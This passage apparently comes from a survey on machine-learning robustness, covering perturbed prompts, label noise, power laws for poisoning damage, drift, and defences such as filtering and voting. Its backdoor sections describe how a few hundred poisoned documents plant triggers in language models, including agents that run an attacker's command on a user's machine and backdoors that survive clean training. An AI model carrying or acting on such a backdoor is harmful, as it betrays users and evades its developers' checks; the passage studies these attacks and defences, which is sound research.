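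The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, makes models more robust. Romanou and colleagues found that it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from word changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to keyboard errors with reasoning off and 14.7 with it on. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but they used only 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The model's accuracies on misspelt prompts with reasoning on and off differ by about two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. On one of the benchmarks, reasoning halved the loss.

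Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, found the strongest models much more resilient. They rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the text along a zigzag, and nearly always told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% and 47% for two open-weight reasoning models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. Some of the open-weight failures may come from a limit on answer length, since unfinished answers counted as wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process scrambled text. The team thinks its safety filters misclassified the text as an attack.

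Such puzzles are unlike what users type, but they preserve every number, so a strong model can recover the question if it works carefully. That may be why reasoning models did so well on them but not on Zhu's misspelt problems. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models coped better than standard ones with irrelevant details in Bangla mathematics problems, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. Longer reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem, since Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer about prompts with distractions.

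## Poisoned and corrupted training data

Corrupted training data change the model itself, unlike the noise described above, which affects a finished model one input at a time. The model can therefore make errors even on undisturbed inputs. The corruption may be accidental, as when software misreads a radiologist's report, or deliberate, in which case it is called poisoning.

### Contamination and the method of learning

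Peter Huber, a statistician, gave the standard description of corrupted data in 1964. He treated them as draws from a mixture,

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q,$$

where $P$ is the distribution the data should come from, $Q$ is some other source, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the data that $Q$ supplies. $Q$ might be a faulty sensor, a careless labeller or an attacker. Whoever analyses the data doesn't know which examples came from it.

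The harm from corrupted data depends on the learning method. Suppose 99 readings from a sensor are 10 and one is 1,000. Their mean is 19.9, nearly twice the true value, and their median is 10. If the bad reading were a million, the mean would be about 10,010 and the median would still be 10.

The mean minimises a loss that sums the squared distances to the readings, while the median's loss sums the distances themselves. With squared distances, a reading's influence on the estimate grows with its distance, so a single wild value can outweigh 99 good ones. With unsquared distances, every reading has the same influence, however far away it is.

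The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to push the estimate as far as they like. The mean of 100 readings has a breakdown point of 1%, because one bad reading is enough. This share approaches zero as the number of readings grows. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest tenth of the readings breaks down at just over 10%.

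A method can give a poor answer well before it breaks down. If all the contamination lies above the clean data, the median of the mixture is the value below which a share $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ of the clean data falls. At $\varepsilon=1\%$ that is the 50.5th percentile, which is harmless, but at 40% it is the 83rd. Accuracy also has a lower limit, so nobody can push it down arbitrarily far. Breakdown for a classifier therefore has to be defined as a particular loss of accuracy, which is the tolerance in the four-part definition of robustness.

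### Wrong labels

Label noise means wrong labels on otherwise ordinary examples. Suppose 1,000 nearly identical X-rays all show pneumonia, but 100 are labelled "no pneumonia". Cross-entropy on these images is lowest when the model assigns pneumonia a probability of 0.9. The model is less confident than it should be, but it still classifies the images correctly if it predicts pneumonia whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. If the model fits the examples by a shared rule, evenly spread errors don't change its prediction until they reach half the labels. If it memorises the wrong labels one by one, the result can be what Sanyal and colleagues described: the errors do little damage on familiar data and much more after a distribution shift.

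Wrong labels do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of image than when they are spread evenly. If 119 of the 11,894 training images in Inácio's study had wrong labels, or 1%, an even spread would make 1% of the labels wrong for every kind of image. But if all 119 fell on a single kind, say 200 images of pneumonia partly hidden behind the heart, about 60% of those images would have the wrong label, and the model would learn to miss that kind of pneumonia. The share $\varepsilon$ is 1% in both cases, so $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't determine the harm.

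A model that makes this mistake may even score higher on test accuracy. If the same software labelled the test set, about 60% of the hidden cases there will also be labelled "no pneumonia". A model that always misses these cases will match 60% of their labels, while one that always recognises them will match 40%. Since such images make up 1.7% of the data, the worse model scores about a third of a percentage point higher. A developer can only discover this with labels from another source, such as radiologists who read the images afresh.

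### How language models degrade

Language models learn from so much web text that some of it is bound to be bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a given share of bad text harms a model's ordinary performance. They trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text, and added different amounts of poison at random positions. The poison consisted of chats in which the reply was either random characters or a passage in French. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, number of training tokens and schedule. They tested both on the same clean text.

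They compared the models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The degradation is the relative increase,

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1,$$

so a rise from 20 to 20.2 is a degradation of 1%. Halder and colleagues found that it approximately followed a power law,

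$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

with an exponent $a$ that was generally not a whole number. It also changed during training. In the smaller models the measured exponent started near 1 and fell, while in the larger ones it started near 1 and rose. At the end of the planned training, both $a$ and $C$ were higher for larger models.

The exponent makes a great difference when $\varepsilon$ is small. The table sets $C=1$ purely for illustration.

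| Exponent | Degradation with 1% poison | Degradation with 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 0.4% |

With an exponent of $a=0.8$, 1% of poison does about 250 times as much damage as with $a=2$. Cleaning the data also helps less when the exponent is smaller. Removing 90% of the poison eliminates 99% of the degradation if $a=2$ but only 84% if $a=0.8$.

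### Why the exponent is not simply 2

One would expect an exponent of 2 if the loss varies smoothly and training on clean data reaches its minimum. Take a model with one parameter $\theta$, a clean loss of $\theta^2/2$ and a poison loss of $(\theta-1)^2/2$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data is poisoned, the combined loss $(1-\varepsilon)\theta^2/2+\varepsilon(\theta-1)^2/2$ has its minimum at $\theta=\varepsilon$. The poison therefore moves the parameter in proportion to its share, but raises the clean loss by only $\varepsilon^2/2$ because the clean loss is flat at its minimum.

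Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds with any number of parameters. Let $g$ be the gradient of the poison loss at the clean optimum $\theta_0$, where the gradient of the clean loss is zero. Let $H$ be the curvature of the clean training loss there, and $G$ the curvature of the loss on clean test data. Then

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,\qquad \Delta\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}GH^{-1}g.$$

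The exponent describes how harm grows with the share of poisoned data, $\varepsilon$, not how large the harm is. The squared error of the mean of the sensor readings is $(990\,\varepsilon)^2$, which also grows with the square of $\varepsilon$, but it is already about 98 at $\varepsilon=1\%$.

If training stops where the clean test loss still has a nonzero slope, moving the parameters has a first-order effect on that loss, and the exponent can be 1. To get fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues used heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but common enough to matter. In their simplified regression model, a value exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-q}$. With $q=2$, for example, one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. Clipping protects the learner by replacing any value above a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$.

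Clipping has a cost, because some of the extreme values are genuine and carry information. The error from losing them shrinks like $\tau^{-(q-1)}$ as the threshold rises, while the influence of the poison grows like $\varepsilon\tau$. With plenty of data per parameter, the increase in the clean loss is roughly

$$\big(\tau^{-(q-1)}+\varepsilon\tau\big)^2.$$

The best threshold makes the two terms similar in size, which happens when $\tau$ is about $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$. Each term is then about $\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$, and its square is about $\varepsilon^a$, with $a=2-2/q$. The exponent $a$ is 1 for $q=2$ and 0.8 for $q=5/3$, and it approaches 2 as the tail gets lighter.

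The result changes if there are only a few examples per parameter. A poisoned example can then move the parameter it affects by an amount of order $\tau$, because there is little clean data to offset it. Poison contributes $\varepsilon\tau^2$ instead of $(\varepsilon\tau)^2$, and the exponent becomes $q/(q+2)$. For $q=2$ the exponent is 0.5, so with $C=1$ again, poisoning 1% of the data raises the loss by 0.1 rather than 0.01. Simulations of the regression model matched both formulas.

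This explanation is less certain for the language models, and it has weaker support than the power law measured in them. Halder and colleagues argue that limiting training time acts like clipping, because a model learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Measurements on one model with 168 million parameters were consistent with the heavy tail this requires, but the team acknowledges that several other assumptions are untested. Exponents below 1 are especially hard to explain. For any fixed training time, the team's formula for language models is a sum of terms proportional to $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$, and if both are positive, the sum grows with an exponent between 1 and 2. The team gets lower exponents by letting the training time vary with $\varepsilon$, but the experiments compared models at matching training times.

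### Backdoors

An ordinary test reveals general degradation but may miss a backdoor, which affects only inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose the X-ray model with 94% accuracy is always wrong when an image has a certain small mark in the corner, and one test image in 10,000 happens to have that mark. The backdoor then lowers accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, well below the standard error of 0.24 points for a test with 10,000 images.

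A bigger test set from the same source wouldn't solve the problem, because the mark that triggers the fault would be just as rare in it. But an attacker who can add the mark to images controls how often it appears in use, and therefore the distribution shift that exposes the fault.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text, and also tested the two smallest sizes with half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and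 the team repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after the trigger, which is harmless in itself.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this gave it no visible protection. Researchers had previously usually assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

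The result held in other settings. The team gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a formula fitted to those results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so an attacker would need only a few more if there were a hundred times as much clean data.

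Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. On eight of them, covering subjects such as school science and common sense, the backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version, and it scored slightly higher on four. A buyer who compared the two models only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer the clean one.

### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining, so a backdoor matters more if it survives the later stages. Souly and colleagues continued to train their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. In a fine-tuning experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model saw all the poisoned examples first, and training on 100,000 further clean examples then reduced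 the attack's success nearly to zero.

Training directly against the bad behaviour worked faster. The team used about 100 examples to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer German questions in English, which cut the success rate of a German-language backdoor to below 30%. Similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. But the team knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor would not.

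In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted during pretraining survived three later stages of training on clean data. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used the three stages to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The hidden behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine.

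In the largest model, the backdoor was about as strong after all three clean stages as after the first. With one kind of trigger, the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for another kind. The rate for a single attempt can't be higher than these figures, but a heavily used agent makes many attempts. The models never issued the command in a separate test of ordinary requests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

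These findings are compatible with Souly's. Hu's training data held about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly's 250 documents contained. Souly's later training also used examples that contradicted the hidden behaviour, whereas Hu's clean stages taught the agent to use tools and provided little training signal against its response to the trigger. Neither experiment shows whether clean training generally removes backdoors.

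Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu's experiments. With the more effective trigger, the success rate in 32 attempts was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, also found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoned data. Greater capability doesn't fix this weakness and may make it worse, since a model that learns more from each example does so from bad examples too.

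### A count or a share

Halder's law depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, while Souly's result depends on the number of poisoned documents. The two are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. In a hypothetical linear version of the X-ray model, one weight responds to a corner mark that occurs only in poisoned images, and other weights respond to features of the lungs. Clean images have no mark, so training on them doesn't change the mark's weight. Each poisoned image moves it in the same direction, so 250 poisoned images move it 250 times, whether there are ten thousand clean images or ten million.

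Every training image updates the weights that respond to the lungs. Clean and poisoned images change these weights in conflicting ways, so general degradation depends on the share of images that are poisoned. Real networks don't separate features this neatly, which may be why further training on clean data gradually removes some backdoors.

In Souly's largest model, the poison was 1.6 millionths of the data. With $C=1$ and an exponent of 0.8, the degradation under Halder's law would be about 0.002%, far too little for a benchmark to detect. This calculation applies the law to shares well below those that Halder's team studied, where they warn that the exponent may change, but the degradation would have to be hundreds of times larger before anyone noticed it.

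Targeted attacks may also depend on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that gives a model a more favourable attitude to a chosen subject. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as training on 4,000 and 6,000, so the post concludes that the percentage matters and not the count. That comparison alone can't settle the question, because if 2,000 poisoned examples were already more than enough, doubling them would make no difference even if the count were what mattered. Still, the conclusion fits the linear picture, because an attitude can affect many ordinary answers, and clean examples are therefore more likely to counteract it than a response to a rare trigger.

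A low percentage of bad data therefore reassures a developer about general quality, but not about backdoors. A contract that capped poisoned tokens at 0.001% would have allowed six times as many poisoned documents as the 250 in the training data of Souly's 13-billion-parameter model.

### Tracing and filtering the data

The simplest defence is to know where the data came from. If a hospital records which clinic supplied each X-ray and which version of the software labelled it, the developer can remove a bad batch and train again. For web data, a developer can store a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code computed from its contents, and use it later to check that nobody has altered the file. Fingerprints don't help if the file was already bad when the developer collected it.

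Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. Suppose a collection has 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned documents while wrongly discarding 1% of the good ones. About 12 poisoned documents get through, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly's experiments, and two million good documents are lost, which most developers could accept. A 95% catch rate is hard to achieve, however, because an attacker can write poison that resembles ordinary text, and a filter tested on known attacks may do much worse on a new one.

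Developers can also look for a backdoor after training. Souly and colleagues list several approaches, including checking inputs for odd strings of text, trying to reconstruct triggers, altering inputs to disable a trigger, and comparing a model's internals with those of clean and backdoored models. Each approach has gaps. For instance, unusual strings are common in harmless text, so a detector that flags them raises many false alarms. Failing to find a trigger is also weak evidence that none exists, just as failed attacks on an image classifier are weak evidence that it is robust.

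### Robust training and voting

Robust estimation reduces the influence of extreme examples on training, as the median does for extreme values in a set of numbers. A program can limit how far any one example moves the parameters, or ignore the examples with the highest losses, instead of averaging the loss over all examples. This works well against a few extreme errors but is less useful against a backdoor, whose examples need not look extreme and may be easy for the model to fit.

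Ignoring the training examples with the highest losses can also discard the wrong data. Suppose that 12 of the 11,894 training X-rays show a rare disease. The model gets them badly wrong early in training, so a program that ignores the 119 images (1%) with the highest losses may well throw out all 12. The model would then be protected against bad labels but would not learn to recognize the disease. Halder's clipping threshold involves the same trade-off, because clipping removes information that rare examples carry.

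Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data guarantees that a prediction will not change if the number of altered training examples stays below a limit set by the margin of the vote. Suppose a developer splits the training set into 220 parts, trains one model on each and takes the majority answer. For one X-ray, 160 models vote "pneumonia" and 60 vote "no pneumonia", a lead of 100. Changing one training example affects only the part that contains it, so it can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead by two. The answer therefore stays the same if any 49 examples are altered, and at least 50 must be altered to produce a tie.

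The guarantee depends on how the developer assigns examples to parts. If the assignment depends on the image, changing a label affects one part, but replacing an image can affect both the part that loses the old image and the part that gains the new one. The guarantee then covers only about half as many replacements as label changes. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model whose data haven't changed casts the same vote as before.

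This makes it unnecessary to test every way of choosing 119 images to corrupt, which nobody could do. A developer instead counts the test images on which the correct answer leads by a wide enough margin. Their share is a lower bound on test accuracy, whichever 119 training images an attacker corrupts. The bound also holds for test images that contain a trigger, because a backdoor can only influence models trained on parts of the data that contained poison.

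However, each model learns from very little data. Splitting 11,894 images into 220 parts leaves about 54 per model. To guarantee even one answer against 119 changed labels, as in the invented requirement given earlier, a developer would need at least 239 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 50 images. Such models would probably be too weak to be useful. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take more than 500 separately trained large language models, and because two models rarely write the same long answer, it isn't obvious what they would vote on. Voting is suitable when the dataset is large, the answers are simple, and the attacker can change only a few examples.

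### A matter of security or of quality

One might object that data poisoning has nothing to do with the quality of a model. Nobody calls accounting software inaccurate because a burglar altered the books, and when someone tampers with training data, the fault lies with whoever failed to keep them out of the data. ISO treats robustness and security separately, which lends the objection some support. Accidental errors and attacks also differ in the evidence available about them. A hospital can estimate how often its labelling software makes mistakes, but the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones because attackers choose when to act and adapt to defences.

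The objection doesn't apply to accidental corruption, which involves no attacker. Even when the corruption is deliberate, the outcome depends partly on the learning method. A reading of 1,000 moves the mean to 19.9 and leaves the median at 10, whether a loose wire or a saboteur produced it. Likewise, two training methods given the same tampered data can produce models that misdiagnose different numbers of patients, which is a difference in quality if quality means how well a model serves its use.

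Robustness to poisoning depends on the training method and the supply of data, so a buyer can't establish it by testing the finished model on ordinary inputs. The buyer has to ask where the data came from, who could change them, and how much corruption the method can withstand. Security measures keep the fraction of corrupted data, $\varepsilon$, small, and a robust method limits the damage that a given $\varepsilon$ can do. A developer who relies on security alone has to keep out every one of a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

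Checking the original training data for poisoning covers only the original model, because each later round of retraining can introduce new poisoned data.

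## Drift and how long a model stays good

Even if a model was trained on clean data and its parameters stay fixed, it can get worse after release because the cases it is used on can change. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time while a model is in use. One argument for robustness is that a robust model should withstand drift and so last longer. Whether it does depends on what is drifting, and the benefit has to be weighed against updating the model instead.

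### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

One can split the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and answers $Y$ in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$, the mix of inputs, while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. It can happen when a district's population ages and more X-rays are taken at the bedside, but the correct diagnosis for any given image stays the same. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, how common each answer is, while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. An infection might make pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so the correct answer for the same input changes, as when a new guideline redefines a finding.

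The definitions of label shift and concept drift overlap. In the invented outbreak described earlier, pneumonia became more common, and the chance that a patient with a certain shadow had it rose from 47% to 77%. That is label shift, but $P(Y\mid X)$ changed too. Keeping the name "concept drift" for changes that a new base rate can't explain is useful because the remedies differ.

Label shift can ruin a model's usefulness without affecting its accuracy. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of healthy people (its specificity). If a share $\pi$ of those tested are ill, the share of positive results that are right is

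$$\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The share of positive results that are correct falls from 67% to 15% when the proportion of patients who are ill falls from 10% to 1%. The test itself does not change, and its overall accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to about 95.0%, because more of the people tested are healthy. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss that more than four in five positive results are now false.

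The error is easy to correct once somebody knows the new base rate. When 10% of patients were ill, a person with a positive result had 2 to 1 odds of being ill. When the rate fell to 1%, the odds of illness among everyone tested fell from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, a factor of 11. Dividing the odds after a positive result by the same factor gives 2 to 11, or a probability of 15%. A program that outputs probabilities can apply this correction to every patient without retraining.

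The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined 27.8 million of its yearly scores. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who later died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 14.3% for 2020 scores, while accuracy and AUROC hardly changed.

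The drop in the outcome's base rate, from 3.8% to 3.0% of all patients, accounts for nearly all of this fall. In 2016 the flagged tenth contained about 48% of all cases, and if it had still done so in 2020, about 14% of the flagged patients would have been cases. The change was probably not pure label shift, since people with the same illness may have stayed away from hospital during the pandemic. Correcting the probabilities wouldn't have changed who was flagged, because the correction keeps patients in the same order and the system always flags the top tenth.

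### How fast models age

The best-known broad study of ageing is now several years old. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time they picked a random date $t_0$, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from $\Delta t$ days later. They measured ageing by the ratio

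$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta t)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

Quality declined over time in 91% of the pairs, whether slightly or severely. Stronger evidence for the value of robustness is that two models could age differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. How fast a model ages therefore depends on the model as well as on the world around it.

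Performance dropped more in *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of dated photos, satellite images, medical records and texts. For example, a model trained to tell the gender of students in American yearbook photos from before 1970 was right on 98.0% of held-out photos from those years and 79.5% of later ones. But the researchers chose datasets on which performance dropped, so their results can't show how often models get worse over time.

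Several recent clinical studies found that models got worse only slowly, at least at ranking patients by risk. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models, each trained on a single year of Hong Kong data, on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model and 0.881 for the 2013 model, which was the best. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* found that performance hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, when resistance rates were also fairly stable.

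A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) tests a score built on a 2015 survey of US students by applying it, unchanged, to four later surveys. The score's AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 through 2023, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

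In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC over the six test years was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 it had on the training years, but its error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is probably too low to be a fair baseline, since the model had been fitted to those years. The hospital had about 208 visits a day, so probabilities that were off by 3.6 percentage points on average would be enough to produce an error of 7.42, even if the model ranked every patient correctly.

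A fixed fraud detection model degraded faster in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026). Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. The score fell most steeply as fraud became rarer, which lowers the share of alarms that are right, as rarity did for the medical test.

### Language models after their training data end

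Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate language models, each with 411 million parameters, on single years of web text. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the cost of the time gap is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

The loss in performance grew smoothly with the gap between the model's training year and the year of the text. It was larger for text from after the training year, which is the case developers always face, than for text from before it. Some of the change came from how the text was collected, however. In 2017 the organisation that crawls the web for these datasets widened its coverage, and the number of distinct websites in them doubled or tripled.

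A model can have higher loss on new text without performing worse on tasks. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested task performance by asking models to predict events in daily news from 2020 to 2024. Performance fell over that period by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent articles helped, but the decline remained. Those models are now old, and some of their early success may have come from memorization, because their training data could include reports of the events.

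*Test of Time* (2025) provides evidence for that explanation. Eight leading models showed no decline over 26 months on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers. Others had reported a clear drop on a programming benchmark after the end of the training data, but the drop disappeared when a model rephrased the problems, even though the solutions stayed the same. If models had memorised the older problems, their scores on those problems were inflated, and the apparent ageing was partly the loss of that advantage.

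A model's knowledge goes out of date when facts change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes tests of eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had been revised. The models did much worse on these and often gave the old answer, since most of the literature in their training data predated the revision. This is concept drift, and a user can't always tell which questions it affects. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), the training cutoff a developer states can differ by months or years from the one that tests of the model's knowledge suggest.

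Performance can also drift in different directions on different tasks. When Thomas and colleagues grouped test questions by the year of their source, two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer questions about scientific citations and better on newer questions about news. Averaging over all years hides such trends. For 19 open models on 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting it from the mean of all earlier years.

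### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that helps to show which kinds of drift robustness can help with. Let $\epsilon_S(h)$ be the error of a yes-or-no model $h$ on the source distribution, where it was trained, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ its error on the target distribution, which it meets later. Then

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda.$$

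Here $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model of the kind being considered can achieve. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of such models, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda=\epsilon_S(h^*)+\epsilon_T(h^*)$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms to $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 6%, $\tfrac12 d$ is 10 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 3%, the target error is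 at most 19%.

Under covariate shift, a rule that gave the best answers before the shift still gives them afterwards. If the developer considers models that can express that rule, and the inputs largely determine the answer, $\lambda$ is small. Error can still rise if the inputs on which $h$ differs from that rule become more common. Robust training can reduce this risk. If the developer considers only models that do not use the marks a scanner leaves on an image, a new scanner creates no new disagreements between them, and the divergence shrinks. Source error may increase, however, if the excluded features carried useful information.

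Under concept drift, $\lambda$ itself grows. Suppose the inputs keep the same distribution but the right answer flips in a share $c$ of cases. As in the earlier COVID-19 example, a fixed model is wrong on each of those inputs either before or after the change, so

$$\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T(h)\ge c.$$

If $c=20\%$, a model with 2% error before the change has at least 18% error afterwards, no matter how robust its training was.

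The upper bound doesn't predict a model's actual error. Rafferty and Rajan could tell X-ray collections apart almost perfectly, which suggests a large divergence, yet their Stanford-trained model did better on the Spanish images than on the Stanford ones. Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ at release either, because it depends on labels that don't exist yet.

### Whether robust training slows ageing

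In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training for robustness slows a model's decline over time. They predicted suicide attempts from hospital records that covered both the pandemic and a change in diagnostic coding systems. Their method, ADAPT, first fits a separate model to each year. It then forms weighted mixtures of these models, discards those that do badly on current data, and treats the rest as possible futures. It chooses the model whose worst loss across those futures is lowest.

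Ageing here means the share of its advantage over guessing that a model loses compared with one trained in the test year. If the model trained in the test year has an AUROC of 0.80 and the older model has 0.77, the loss is 10%, because guessing scores 0.50. The table compares ADAPT with four other methods. Its last column gives the average AUROC of models trained in earlier years and tested on patients from 2020.

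| Method | AUROC in the training year | Loss after 8 years | AUROC of older models in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.65% | 0.881 |
| Maximin (worst case over all past years) | 0.730 | 5.16% | 0.808 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% | 0.846 |
| TransGLM (borrows from similar years) | 0.794 | 18.0% | 0.850 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | over 17% | 0.829 |

ADAPT lost less than half as much as a model trained only on the current year. That comparison exaggerates the effect of robust training, because ADAPT was also trained on many more patients. The pooled model also used all the years, so the difference between 12.1% and 7.65% is a fairer estimate of the method's effect.

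Maximin models lost accuracy most slowly over eight years, but they were the least accurate from the start, and the older ones were still the worst in 2020. A slow decline is therefore not enough to recommend a model. Suppose one model starts at 94% accuracy and loses two points a year, while another starts at 91% and loses one. If a hospital requires at least 88%, both last three years, and the first is more accurate until the end of that period. If the minimum is 86%, the first lasts four years and the second five.

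ADAPT relies on future data resembling a mixture of past data. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures. In their simulations, every method did worst when it was trained before an abrupt change and tested after it, though ADAPT's performance declined more slowly than that of the others.

Older evidence is less encouraging. Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 other methods, several designed to make models robust to distribution shift. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for hospital deaths, where it gives AUROC times 100.

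| Task | Ordinary training, same period | Ordinary training, later period | Best other method, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Hospital deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| News categories | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Categories of scientific papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

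Even the best method for each task left a gap. Choosing that method after seeing the results makes the gap look smaller than a developer should expect, because the best method was different for nearly every task and a developer cannot know in advance which it will be.

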